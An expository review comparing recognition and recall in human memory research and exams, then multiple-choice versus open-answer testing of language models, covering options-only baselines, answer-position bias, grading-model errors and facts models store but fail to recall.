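Scores on two test formats can differ even if both rely on the same memory store. *Graceful forgetting* (2025) treats a memory as a statistical distribution. In recognition, a person judges how well the shown item fits the distribution. In recall, they generate a sample from it, which may not match anything they saw. Under this account, someone could draw an item inaccurately but choose it correctly using the same stored information.

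### Words that people recalled but did not recognise

Tulving's 1968 experiment tested whether people can always recognise what they can recall. Sixteen students each learned 48 pairs of short words that belong together. Half learned pairs such as TOOTH-ACHE and AIR-PORT, and the other half learned pairs with the same first words but different second ones, such as TOOTH-PICK and AIR-CRAFT. In each round after the first, they saw the first word, tried to say the second, and then saw the whole pair. They continued until they had completed the list twice without a mistake, which took five to nine rounds.

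Tulving then gave the students a sheet with the second words from both lists, 96 in all, in alphabetical order and asked them to tick the ones they had learned. They could take as long as they liked. On average they ticked 43.4 of their 48 words and fewer than one wrong word. The highest score was 47, so all 16 students failed to recognise at least one word they had just produced twice in a row.

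Tulving's explanation is that TOOTH brings back the learned pair better than ACHE does alone. He did not think recall could beat recognition when the cues are the same. He expected that recognition would have been at least as good as recall if the sheet had also shown the first words, and that students would have recalled far fewer words without them. The comparison is therefore between recognition and cued recall, which Wilson and Criss (2017) describe as a hybrid of recall and recognition. The subject gets a cue, as in recognition, but has to produce the answer, as in free recall.

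Caution probably explains some of the misses. The average scores imply a d′ of about 3.4 and a criterion of about 0.4, which is slightly strict. With the same memory and a neutral criterion, the students would have missed about two words instead of 4.6, and ticked about two wrong words. Tulving used each list's words as lures for the other group, which cancels out any preference for particular words but doesn't correct for people's reluctance to tick words they are unsure of.

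In 1973, Tulving and Thomson found a much larger gap. Hannon and Craik (2001), in *Encoding specificity revisited*, describe the procedure. People first studied words in capitals beside weak associates, for example WATER beside *whisky*. The instructions told them to learn the capitalised word and to note that the other might help later. They then saw a strong associate of each studied word, such as *lake*, and wrote down six words it brought to mind, often including the studied word. Next they circled any of the words they had written that they remembered studying. Finally, they saw the original weak associates and tried to recall the words studied with them.

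In Tulving and Thomson's first experiment, people wrote down words in response to strong associates, then circled 24% of the studied words they had written. When they saw the original associates, they recalled 63% of all the studied words, whether or not they had written them. If they recalled written and unwritten words at about the same rate, they must have recalled at least 39% of the written words (63 minus 24) without having recognised them, which is more than 60% of the written words they recalled.

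Neither a single memory strength nor the simple version of the two-step account can explain this result. People thought of the right word and failed to recognize it, but later recalled it. The result fits the cue-matching account well, because *whisky* suggests water as a drink and *lake* suggests water to swim in.

### Objections and replies

Defenders of the two-step account replied that the same spelling can stand for different items in memory. The port in "airport" is not a harbour, and someone who reads PORT alone may check the wrong one. If so, people should be able to recognise names with only one meaning whenever they can recall them. Experimenters tested names such as Kierkegaard and found that people failed to recognise only 1.4% of those they could recall. This reply preserves the two-step account only by dropping the assumption that a recognition test always supplies the right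 candidate. Testers still face the same difficulty, because people may fail to recognise a word when they see it out of context.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on the words. In Tulving and Thomson's study, people recognised QUEEN and STUPID more than half the time, but nobody recognised COLD or WATER, although at least 13 people had written down each. The average of 24% therefore describes few of the individual words. Other researchers found the failure mostly when people had studied an adjective beside a noun.

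Hannon and Craik suspected that people recognise a word when they think of it in the same sense as when they studied it. They tested this on 60 people, using common nouns. Someone might study WOMAN beside a word with a similar meaning (*milkmaid*), a contrasting word (*groom*) or an unrelated word (*floor*). Later the person wrote down four associates of either *female* or *man*. The table gives the share of studied words that people recognised among those they had written.

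| Word seen during study | Later prompt similar in meaning | Later prompt contrasting in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Similar in meaning | 46% | 46% |
| Contrasting in meaning | 32% | 53% |
| Unrelated | 27% | 36% |

People recognised about 50% of the targets on average when the word studied beside the target and the later prompt were both similar to it or both contrasted with it, and 39% when one was similar and the other contrasting. The later prompt made a difference only for targets studied beside a contrasting word. Hannon and Craik conclude that recognition depends on both the match between the two contexts and how much meaning the first one gave the target.

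They also had 20 other people rate how alike the senses of each target were in the two contexts. These ratings matter because the cue-matching account is circular if the only evidence for a good match is that people remembered. But the table may not be a fair comparison. People wrote down 72% of the targets when both contexts were similar in meaning, and only 39% when an unrelated word had come first and a contrasting prompt second, so the words they wrote down in the harder condition may have been unusually easy ones.

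Training may have contributed too. Hannon and Craik encouraged people to relate the words in each pair by giving them two practice lists of 30 pairs and testing both by cued recall. This training prepares people well to recall WATER when given *whisky*, but badly to recognise WATER alone. Supporters of cue matching can reply that their account predicts this. Still, the training makes it harder to say how often people fail to recognise things they have learned in ordinary life.

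In the strictest form of the account, Thomson and Tulving held that a cue's usefulness depends on how people stored the word, however strongly the cue and the word are otherwise associated. But when other researchers repeated part of that work, strong associates that people had not seen during study did help them recall the words. A cue can apparently work through general knowledge as well as through the original context. This doesn't undo the recognition failures, which several groups reproduced.

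### Common words and rare words

People tend to recall common words better than rare ones, but recognise rare words better. In a yes/no test, they accept more rare words than common words among those they studied, and fewer among those they didn't. Wilson and Criss mention this pattern, the word-frequency mirror effect, among the findings that led researchers to build new kinds of memory model. A change in the criterion can't produce it, because greater caution would lower the acceptance rates for both studied and unstudied words.

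The two-step account, which explained recognition failure poorly, better explains why people recall common words more often but recognise rare words more often. If people think of 60% of the common words from a list and recognise 80% of those, they recall 48%. If they think of only 35% of the rare words but recognise 90% of those, they recall about 32%. Common words come to mind easily, but people have met them in so many other places that they may struggle to tell whether a particular one was on the list.

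The single-strength account would require common words to be stronger than rare words in one test and weaker in the other. Cue matching allows a reversal, because the tests provide different cues, but it doesn't predict which words will do better in which test. The account based on recollection and familiarity also requires an extra assumption. If people recognise rare words better because they recollect more about them, they should recall them better too, unless common words are easier to find in memory or to link together.

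McDaniel and Bugg (2008) point out that many effects in free recall hold only for a particular mixture of items. For example, the advantage of common words over rare ones is most reliable when people study the two kinds in separate lists. In mixed lists it often shrinks or disappears. One possible reason is that people use the order of a list to recall it, and unusual words draw attention away from the order. An experimenter who used separate lists for recall and a mixed list for recognition could therefore mistake an effect of the lists for an effect of the test format.

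### Exams put people in nearly the same order

The reversal with words concerns how the formats rank items. The largest body of evidence on how they rank people comes from exams. *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items* (Rodriguez, 2003) combined 56 correlations between multiple-choice and written-answer tests from 29 studies. The correlations varied a lot but were generally high. The average was close to 1 when both tests asked the same questions and lower when the questions differed, particularly when the written test used essays.

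These correlations are corrected for measurement error. An exam's reliability is the correlation expected between two equivalent versions of the exam. To estimate how closely the underlying abilities are related, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two exams each have a reliability of 0.8 and their scores correlate at 0.76, the corrected correlation is 0.76/0.8, or 0.95. Students' actual marks on the two exams agree less closely than they would if their correlation were 0.95.

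In *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, Traub and Fisher (1977) gave 199 eighth-grade pupils the same mathematical and verbal questions in three formats: written answers, ordinary multiple choice, and multiple choice in which pupils marked the alternatives they thought were wrong. The formats seemed to measure the same ability in mathematics, but there was weak evidence that they measured different abilities in verbal comprehension.

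Much larger tests give similar results. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) analysed PIRLS and TIMSS, two international studies of schoolchildren's reading and mathematics. In a German sample of 7,581 children, reading scores in both formats correlated at about 0.5 with school grades in German, and the two correlations differed by only 0.01. For mathematics the difference was 0.02. However, multiple-choice questions measured average readers more precisely, while written answers were more precise for weak and strong readers.

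Some researchers think the formats measure different things. *Do Constructed-Response and Multiple-Choice Questions Measure the Same Thing?* reached this conclusion using several years of results from introductory economics courses at a university. It found that the part of each student's written-answer score that the multiple-choice score could not explain predicted later results in economics and in other courses.

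The remainder could have predicted later results even if both formats measured a single ability. Suppose they do, each with a reliability of 0.8. The multiple-choice score would measure the ability imperfectly, so the remainder of the written score would still correlate with the ability at about 0.3. A second multiple-choice exam would also leave a useful remainder. To show that written answers add something of their own, researchers would have to show that these answers improve the prediction more than extra multiple-choice questions of equal reliability would.

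The tests in memory experiments often differ in more than format. In *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, for example, people recall four-letter words from pairs and recognise six-letter words from ordinary lists, so a weak correlation between the two tests could come from the material rather than the format. Rodriguez found the highest correlations between tests that used the same questions.

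### Why the scenes gave a different answer

The scene-drawing study used the same photographs to test recognition and drawing, but the number of people who recognised a photograph was almost unrelated to the number who drew it (the correlation was −0.08). This doesn't contradict Rodriguez, because he compared people rather than photographs.

The scores for individual photographs were also noisy. Each of the 30 people studied 30 of the 60 photographs, so about 15 people studied each photograph. The standard error is therefore about 7.5 percentage points for a photograph's recognition rate and 12.7 points for its drawing rate. If the real differences between photographs had a standard deviation of 5 points in recognition and 12 points in drawing, the reliabilities would be roughly 0.31 and 0.47, and a real correlation of 0.5 would appear as only about 0.19.

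The correlation of −0.08 is based on 60 photographs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.18. If the assumed differences are about right, the result is compatible with a true correlation of almost 0.5, but not with one as high as those between exams. Knowing which photographs people recognise best probably helps only a little, if at all, in predicting which ones they can draw.

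A narrow range of scores also weakens correlations. If two tests correlate at 0.8 across a whole population, the correlation falls to about 0.55 in a group selected so that scores on one test vary half as much. Most people in the scene study scored near the top of the recognition scale, and the correlation of 0.30 across people has a confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.60. Exam researchers usually have hundreds or thousands of students whose abilities vary widely.

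Sweeney, Healy and Smeaton (2024), in *Reconciling the Rift Between Recognition and Recall*, dealt with the narrow range by choosing 32 three-second videos from the extremes, half from the 100 that people in an earlier study had recognised most often and half from the 100 they had recognised least often. The 35 people in the final analysis watched the videos in sets of four. After each set, they drew and described a scene from one of the videos. They then did the same with a frame of that video in view, which gave a measure of each person's skill at drawing and describing.

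People never forgot or mixed up the easily recognised videos, but they forgot or mixed up the others nine times in 140. For the easily recognised videos, the descriptions they wrote from memory were also more similar to the ones they wrote with the frame in view, averaging 0.83 against 0.67 for the others. The drawings gave weaker evidence, because even among the best of them the corresponding similarities were 0.73 and 0.65, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

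Sweeney and colleagues report a p-value of 0.002 for the difference in forgetting, but the calculation treats the nine failures as independent. They involved only five videos, and three people forgot or mixed up the same one. Comparing five of 16 videos with none of 16 gives a p-value of about 0.04. The study is reasonable evidence that recognition and recall are related across items. It can't show how closely they are related in an ordinary collection, because it left out the middle of the range, which makes a correlation larger.

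Sweeney and colleagues also cite Broers and Busch, who asked people, for each picture they called old, whether they remembered details of it or just knew they had seen it. Highly memorable pictures produced more recollection but no more familiarity. Sweeney and colleagues infer that pictures people recognise well are also pictures they recall well. But people who say they remember details haven't had to reproduce any, so this is still evidence from recognition alone. Broers and Busch also found that people recognised some memorable pictures mostly through familiarity, and one would expect people to recognise those pictures but be unable to draw them.

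### Predicting one format from the other

For a single item, the accounts allow different predictions.

| Account | If a person reproduces the item | If a person recognises the item | If a person fails to recognise the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| One memory strength | They would also recognise it | They may be unable to reproduce it | They could not reproduce it |
| Thinking of candidates, then checking | They would recognise it, if they take it in the same sense | They may fail to think of it | They could not reproduce it, unless they took it in another sense |
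| Match between cue and context | They may fail to recognise it out of context | They may be unable to reproduce it with the cue in the recall test | They may still reproduce it with a better cue |
| Recollection and familiarity | They would usually recognise it | They may have only a feeling of familiarity | They would usually be unable to reproduce it |

All four accounts agree that a person who recognises something may be unable to reproduce it, but they disagree about what a failure to recognise implies. Tulving and Thomson's results support the cue-matching account on this point, at least for words that people learned in one context and saw in another. Before concluding that someone has lost a memory, a tester should therefore restore as much of the original context as possible.

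No single account explains all the findings. Cue matching best explains recognition failure, and the two-step account most clearly explains the results for common and rare words. The two can also be combined if people think of candidates and then check them in a way that depends on context.

Predictions about how people will rank across formats are safer if the questions are the same and the group has a wide range of ability. Under the single-strength account, the ranking should hold for any group, but under the others it can change when groups differ in one part of the process. For example, older adults who have lost more recollection than familiarity could fall behind younger adults in reproduction while keeping up on an easy recognition test.

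Even if scores on a multiple-choice exam and a written exam had a correlation of 1, a student who chose the right answer to question 12 might not have been able to write it. A teacher can use multiple-choice marks to decide who needs extra lessons, but has to ask a student for the formula for the area of a circle to find out whether the student can write it.

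## Multiple choice and open answers in tests of language models

Developers usually report the abilities of language models as scores on benchmarks, which are public sets of questions with an answer key. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice exams. MMLU, one of the most widely used, has about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects. People seldom give a language model four answers to choose from, so testers also hide the options and ask for an open answer, in the model's own words. Average scores on the same questions are usually lower for open answers. Part of the gap comes from lucky guesses and clues in the options, and part from faults in the open version.

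### Letters, probabilities and graders

In the usual multiple-choice test, the model sees the question and the labelled options and writes a letter, which a program compares with the answer key. Testers can also compare the probabilities that the model gives to the letters, or hide the options and calculate how probable each one is as a continuation of the question (cloze scoring). In both cases, the most probable option counts as the model's answer. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, points out that companies rarely reveal these probabilities for models that they run on their own servers. Testers of commercial models therefore mostly rely on the written letter.

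Open answers need a grader. The simplest is a program that accepts a reply only if it has the same words as a reference answer (exact match). It grades the same reply the same way every time, but it rejects "JFK" when the reference answer is "John F. Kennedy". A person can recognise different wordings of the same answer but takes much longer than a program or another language model. The model can compare the reply with a reference answer, or it can grade from the question and reply alone, but then it must be able to answer the question itself.

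Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, call the comparison with a reference "answer matching" and test it against the alternatives. They began with MATH, a set of mathematics problems, because a program can check mathematical answers reliably. They measured how well each scoring method agreed with that program on the replies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to the hardest problems. Their measure, Scott's π, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

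| Scoring method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the open answer with a reference | 0.98 |
| A model with 1.7 billion parameters does the same | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grades the open answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| The tested model accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

The figure for multiple choice is low because choosing an answer is easier than producing one, not because anyone marked the letters wrongly. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but produced a wrong answer. When it had to accept or reject each option separately, it got about 50% of the questions right, close to the 52% its open answers scored under answer matching. But π was only 0.43, so the model often got different questions right in the two formats.

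Chandak and colleagues then had people grade 800 replies by four leading models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. They analysed only the questions that both graders thought were clear without the options and had a single right answer, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. On these, recent models given a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as two people agreed with each other. Models grading without a reference did worse, and over 80% of the leading ones' errors came from accepting wrong answers. Because the questions were so specialised, the people also graded by comparing replies with the reference, so their agreement with the models does not show that the references were right.

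The format also changed which of 17 models looked best. Without answer options, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up the rankings, while R1-Distill Llama 70B fell on MMLU-Pro and WizardLM 2 fell on GPQA-Diamond. Chandak and colleagues think commercial models may rise because companies tune them for chat, where people ask open questions.

### Options without a question

A model can sometimes pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. Its score without the question is called the options-only baseline. To measure it, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this on part of each benchmark, then tested it on items it had not seen in training. The last column of the table shows scores after the usual correction for guessing.

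| Benchmark | Chance level | Options-only baseline | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (picture also hidden) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Adding lures can make it easier for a model to find the right answer without seeing the question. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra lures, bringing each question up to ten options. This cut the chance level from 25% to 10%, yet accuracy from the options alone rose slightly. Lures written by a language model may share a style that gives them away. Removing such clues is also difficult. GoldenSwag's questions were selected from an older benchmark partly because models did badly on them when prompted with the options alone, but a model trained on the options still found the right one 93%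 of the time.

These figures show how much information about the answer the options contain, not how much of it an ordinary model uses. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can see the question may not need the clues in the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) also found options-only scores above chance, but reasoning before answering raised scores more when models saw the full question than when they saw only the options. Most of the improvement therefore came from better use of the question.

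The baseline can replace the chance level in the correction for guessing. A score of 80% on MMLU-Pro corrects to 78% if the model guesses blindly among ten options whenever it doesn't know the answer. If it guesses from the options as accurately as the untrained Qwen3-4B did, the corrected score is 74%, and if it does so as accurately as the trained version, 66%. These estimates assume that the clues in the options work as well on the questions the model can't answer as on the rest.

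Answer options can also reveal the question. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed 12 models the options from medical exams and asked them to write the missing question. Another model judged that the best of the 12 reconstructed the question 26.8% of the time and the weakest 9.3%. The models may have memorized these public exams or inferred the question from distinctive options, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

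### The same questions with and without options

Some of the best evidence on the size of the gap comes from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six chatbots that could search the web. For 6 April 2026, a language model wrote 150 questions from BBC reports in six languages about details such as dates, places and figures, each with five options. The wrong options included near-miss figures and facts about the wrong person, to make it hard to find the answer by elimination. Five chatbots answered all 150 questions with and without the options, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 100, which gives 850 pairs of answers. The chatbots averaged 86.9% with the options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on which of three grading models marked the open answers. Removing the options lowered scores by between 11 points (Gemini 3 Pro) and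 22 points (GPT-4o mini) but did not change the chatbots' ranking.

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, used 670 calculation problems from atmospheric science. Models either chose one of four answers or wrote a short program to compute the answer. The researchers tested three models in both formats and took the multiple-choice scores of three others from the benchmark's makers. They accepted computed answers within 20% of the reference to allow for small numerical differences. Even so, all six models had higher chance-corrected scores on multiple choice than on computed answers, by margins ranging from 20.5 points for GPT-5.5 to 38.3 for DeepSeek-V4-flash.

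Wrong answer keys caused some of this gap. Ran and colleagues found faults in 19 of the 67 templates used to generate the problems. Removing the faulty problems raised computed-answer scores by 6 to 18 points but multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6, because a model can still pick the expected option when the key is wrong. This left a gap of 12 to 27 points. Having to write a program could also have lowered the computed-answer scores. But on another set of problems, models that program well scored within about three points of their usual result when they wrote out their calculations in prose, so the programming requirement explains little of their gap. For the weakest models, Ran and colleagues regard the measured gap as an upper limit.

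Nananukul and Kejriwal also report a large loss. In September 2026, their 12 models averaged 82.3% on 2,576 medical questions with the options and 50.9% without them, a drop of about 31 points before any correction. But the 2,576 include some questions that make no sense without the options. One begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", and without the list, a model cannot know which true statement the examiner wants.

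*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports a smaller loss on GPQA-Diamond, where the average score of 11 models fell from 66% to 51% and the best score fell from 91% to 77%. Correcting for guessing makes all four results easier to compare.

| Questions | With options | Chance-corrected | Without options | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, average of six chatbots | 86.9% | 83.6% | about 71% | about 13 points |
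| Environmental calculations, average of six models, faulty keys included | 78.6% | 71.4% | 44.7% | about 27 points |
| Medical exams, average of 12 models | 82.3% | 76.4% | 50.9% | about 25 points |
| GPQA-Diamond, average of 11 models | 66% | 55% | 51% | about 4 points |

On GPQA-Diamond, lucky guesses are enough to explain most of the average drop from multiple choice to open answers. They are not enough to explain the best model's drop, since its multiple-choice score after correcting for guessing is 88%, still 11 points above its open-answer score. The correction removes much less of the gap in the other three comparisons.

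The larger model from each company beat the smaller one by 10.1 points on the medical questions with options and by 13.4 points without. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are. This is true, but guessing can explain it without any special weakness in the small models. Guessing among four options shrinks every difference in knowledge by a quarter, because the weaker model has more questions left to guess. A difference of 13.4 points would therefore shrink to about 10 points on a multiple-choice test, almost exactly the 10.1 they measured.

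### Working from the options

If a multiple-choice question offers 2, 3, 4 and 5 as answers, a model that can't solve x³ + x = 30 can try each one and find that 3 works. This takes some mathematics, but much less than the open question requires. A model can also pick the right disease from four options by elimination, even if it couldn't name the disease from the patient's symptoms alone.

The options can also reveal that a model's answer is wrong. Chandak and colleagues found that models typically try to solve the question first. If their answer is not on the list, they try again or check each option. In the environmental problems, models with a badly wrong result often reproduced it in the multiple-choice test and then picked the nearest option. Some wrote that their result was not on the list. In the open test, the same result would have counted as wrong.

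Answer options can mislead a model as well as help it. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) compared five commercial models' multiple-choice and open answers to the same questions about long recordings. In 19% of cases, a model chose the right option but failed the open question, while in 6% it answered the open question correctly but chose a wrong option. The comparison left out another 39% of cases, in which the open answer was partly right. On one question, all five models gave the right open answer, but four then chose a more dramatic wrong option.

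### Option order and favourite letters

Some models choose an answer partly because of its position in the list. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured this by putting the right answer first in every MMLU question, then second, third and fourth. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's scores at its best and worst positions. In the last three columns, the models reasoned before answering.

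| Model | English, letter at once | English, letter at once after five examples | English, with reasoning | Chinese, with reasoning | Arabic, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

With five worked examples in the prompt, the smallest model scored 56.9 points lower when the right answer was B than when it was A. Li and colleagues point out that the right letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed, which can encourage a preference for one letter. In English, the position of the right answer affected larger models less, and reasoning before answering helped most models. DeepSeek-V3.2 became steadier still in its long-reasoning mode. The Chinese and Arabic tests had only 1,425 questions each, so differences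 of a point or two may be chance, but GPT-5.2's 20.8-point difference in Chinese is far too large to be chance.

These figures don't mean that an ordinary MMLU score is wrong by the same amount. If the right answers are spread evenly over A to D, a model that always guesses A is still right a quarter of the time. A preference for one letter lowers the average only when it changes answers that the model would otherwise get right, but it can make the answers to individual questions unreliable even when the average is accurate.

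Always using the same letter for the same meaning can also lower a model's score. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) tested models on how urgently patients need care. A four-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 55.0% when it chose a letter and 71.7% when it answered freely, the opposite of the usual pattern. In the cases behind the gap, it kept choosing B when the right answer was C. Randomly reassigning the letters to the levels of urgency raised its multiple-choice score to 69.8%, but made little difference to two other models.

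*GYROval* reports that researchers disagree about whether models prefer particular letters or particular places in the list. A tester could distinguish these preferences by changing the labels without moving the options. When only the written answers are available, the practical remedy is to ask each question with the options in several orders.

The average score does not show whether such a remedy has worked. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) measured how often a model changes its answer when the options are reordered, and how much its performance varies with the position of the right answer. A two-stage prompt improved both measures for a GPT model on MMLU without significantly changing accuracy. They also hid the options, had the model answer freely, and matched its answer to the option closest in meaning. This kept the order of the options from affecting the answer, but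 accuracy fell significantly. The drop was smaller when a language model did the matching.

### Why testers keep multiple choice

Multiple choice makes scores easy to compare, because two laboratories that mark the same letter against the same key will always agree. It also avoids a risk with open answers, which is that a grading model might accept a vague reply or several answers given at once. Chandak and colleagues did not test such strategies, but they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a high score on answer matching alone would raise suspicion.

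Marking letters costs almost nothing, but the whole test isn't always cheaper. Chandak and colleagues found that, across their 17 models, answer matching cost no more in total than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when given options. Marking can also go wrong. Suzgun and colleagues' main test, with 2,100 questions from February 2026, produced 1,497 errors, and they attribute 137 of these to replies that had the right information in a form the scoring program could not read.

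The options can also help by making a vague question answerable. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions to get a set that was clear without options. The remaining questions came disproportionately from science and mathematics, where single right answers are more common. An open test made from a multiple-choice exam may therefore cover a different mix of subjects, so testers should compare the two formats only on the questions that remain.

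When each format has different questions, comparisons between formats can give opposite results. In *EduArt* (2026), an art-history benchmark, models were more likely to succeed on checkbox questions than on single-choice questions. But *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026), which used an exam on Scrum, a method of managing software projects, found more errors on questions with several right options. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the complete set. These tests differ too much in content and scoring to show which format is harder.

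### Errors in grading open answers

Exact match is too strict for most open answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared it with human judgments of 141 answers to factual questions. Exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 right ones (42%). A looser rule, which accepted any reply containing the reference answer, rejected 19 right answers and accepted two wrong ones.

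A grading model recognises more wordings but grades less accurately when the list of reference answers is out of date or incomplete. Feng and colleagues tested three ways of grading with reference answers on a larger sample of answers. The graders withheld 16% to 20% of the credit that right answers deserved and gave wrong answers 3% to 7% of full credit. When a grader could also use facts retrieved from Wikipedia, the credit withheld from right answers fell to about 8%.

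Other graders make different mistakes. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model's grades for legal answers matched human grades in 88.3% of cases. The model marked right answers wrong in 10.8% of cases and wrong answers right in 0.9%, so its grading gave a score of 62.1%, compared with 72.0% from human grading. *RUMBA* (2026) compared two grading models on the same benchmark. About 64% of one model's errors were too harsh, and about 77% of the other's were too generous.

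*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct for such errors. Let θ be the true share of right answers, q₁ the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The reported score p is then

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a model that gets 20% of the answers right scores 42%, and one that gets 90% right scores 84%. Grading errors raise the weaker model's score and lower the stronger one's, which shrinks the difference between them from 70 points to 42. The correction for guessing is a special case of this formula, in which a lucky guess counts as a wrong answer that the test accepts. With m options, q₁ = 1 and 1 − q₀ = 1/m.

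Grader errors could explain the gap that remains in the news comparison after the correction for guessing. If the graders had been as strict as those that Feng and colleagues tested, an open score of 71% would mean that about 83% to 88% of the answers were right, and the gap would disappear. Errors on that scale are unlikely with fresh questions about a single date or figure. The three graders also agreed on 805 of the 850 answers, but they all used the same reference answers, so they could have shared a mistake. A sample graded by people would be stronger evidence.

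Nananukul and Kejriwal had a veterinarian review 50 of their grading model's verdicts on medical answers, half of them acceptances and half rejections. The veterinarian agreed with 49, so faulty grading probably explains little of the medical gap, though questions that depend on their options may explain more. The answer keys are another weakness, since a newer model judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that all 12 models had missed in the multiple-choice test.

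### Training on several formats

Training a language model on open questions can improve its open answers. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. They trained copies of GLM4-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, on some of the questions and tested them on others. A model got credit for a question in a given format only if it answered at least two of the three wordings correctly.

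| Training | Multiple choice | Open answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 26.6% | 21.1 points |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 26.6% | 26.6 points |
| 30% of questions in all four formats, chosen at random | 51.6% | 30.7% | 20.9 points |
| All questions in all four formats | 52.7% | 34.2% | 18.4 points |

Training on multiple choice alone raised the multiple-choice score and left the open-answer score unchanged, so a developer who reported only the multiple-choice score would have overstated the improvement. The fairest comparison is with the copy trained on 30% of the questions in every format, because it had the same number of training examples. The copy trained on every format of every question had about twice as many. The 30% copy's open-answer score rose by four points, but its multiple-choice score rose too, so the gap between the two hardly changed.

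The share of questions that GLM4-9B answered correctly in all four formats rose from 12.1% to 19.6% with the full training. Liu and colleagues divide this share by the share answered correctly in at least one format, and treat the result as a measure of how well a model's knowledge carries over between formats. But random guessing would get about half of the true/false questions right, so the share correct in at least one format includes many lucky guesses. A model is less likely to answer a question correctly in all four formats by luck.

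Training and test questions were different, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Some of the gain probably came from learning to express knowledge they already had in an open answer. The gain was much smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, where full training raised the score on open answers from 23.4% to 24.6% and left a gap of about 31 points between the formats.

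## Facts a language model can recognise but not produce

When a language model answers an open question wrongly, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it in response to that question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these cases by asking 13 models from Google and OpenAI about the same facts in several ways. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which were very probably in the models' training data, and had Gemini-2.5-Pro, one of the 13 models, write ten questions about each.

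One of the facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two tasks tested whether a model had stored this fact. In one, the model received the opening of the Wikipedia article up to the words "along with bassist" and had to continue the text. In the other, it received the same passage followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. Four open questions tested recall without the passage. Two asked for the bassist, one in words close to the article's and one in casual language, and the other two asked which band Paterson had formed with the three musicians. Four more questions were multiple-choice versions of the open ones.

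Each model answered every question eight times, and a grading model compared the replies with a reference answer. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable replies were right. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of the tasks with the passage, but as known only if it passed all four open questions. The models answered the open questions both with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before the answer), and did the storage tasks only without it.

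| Model | Stored | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning | Stored but not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% | 19.6% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% | 31.6% |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 13.0% |

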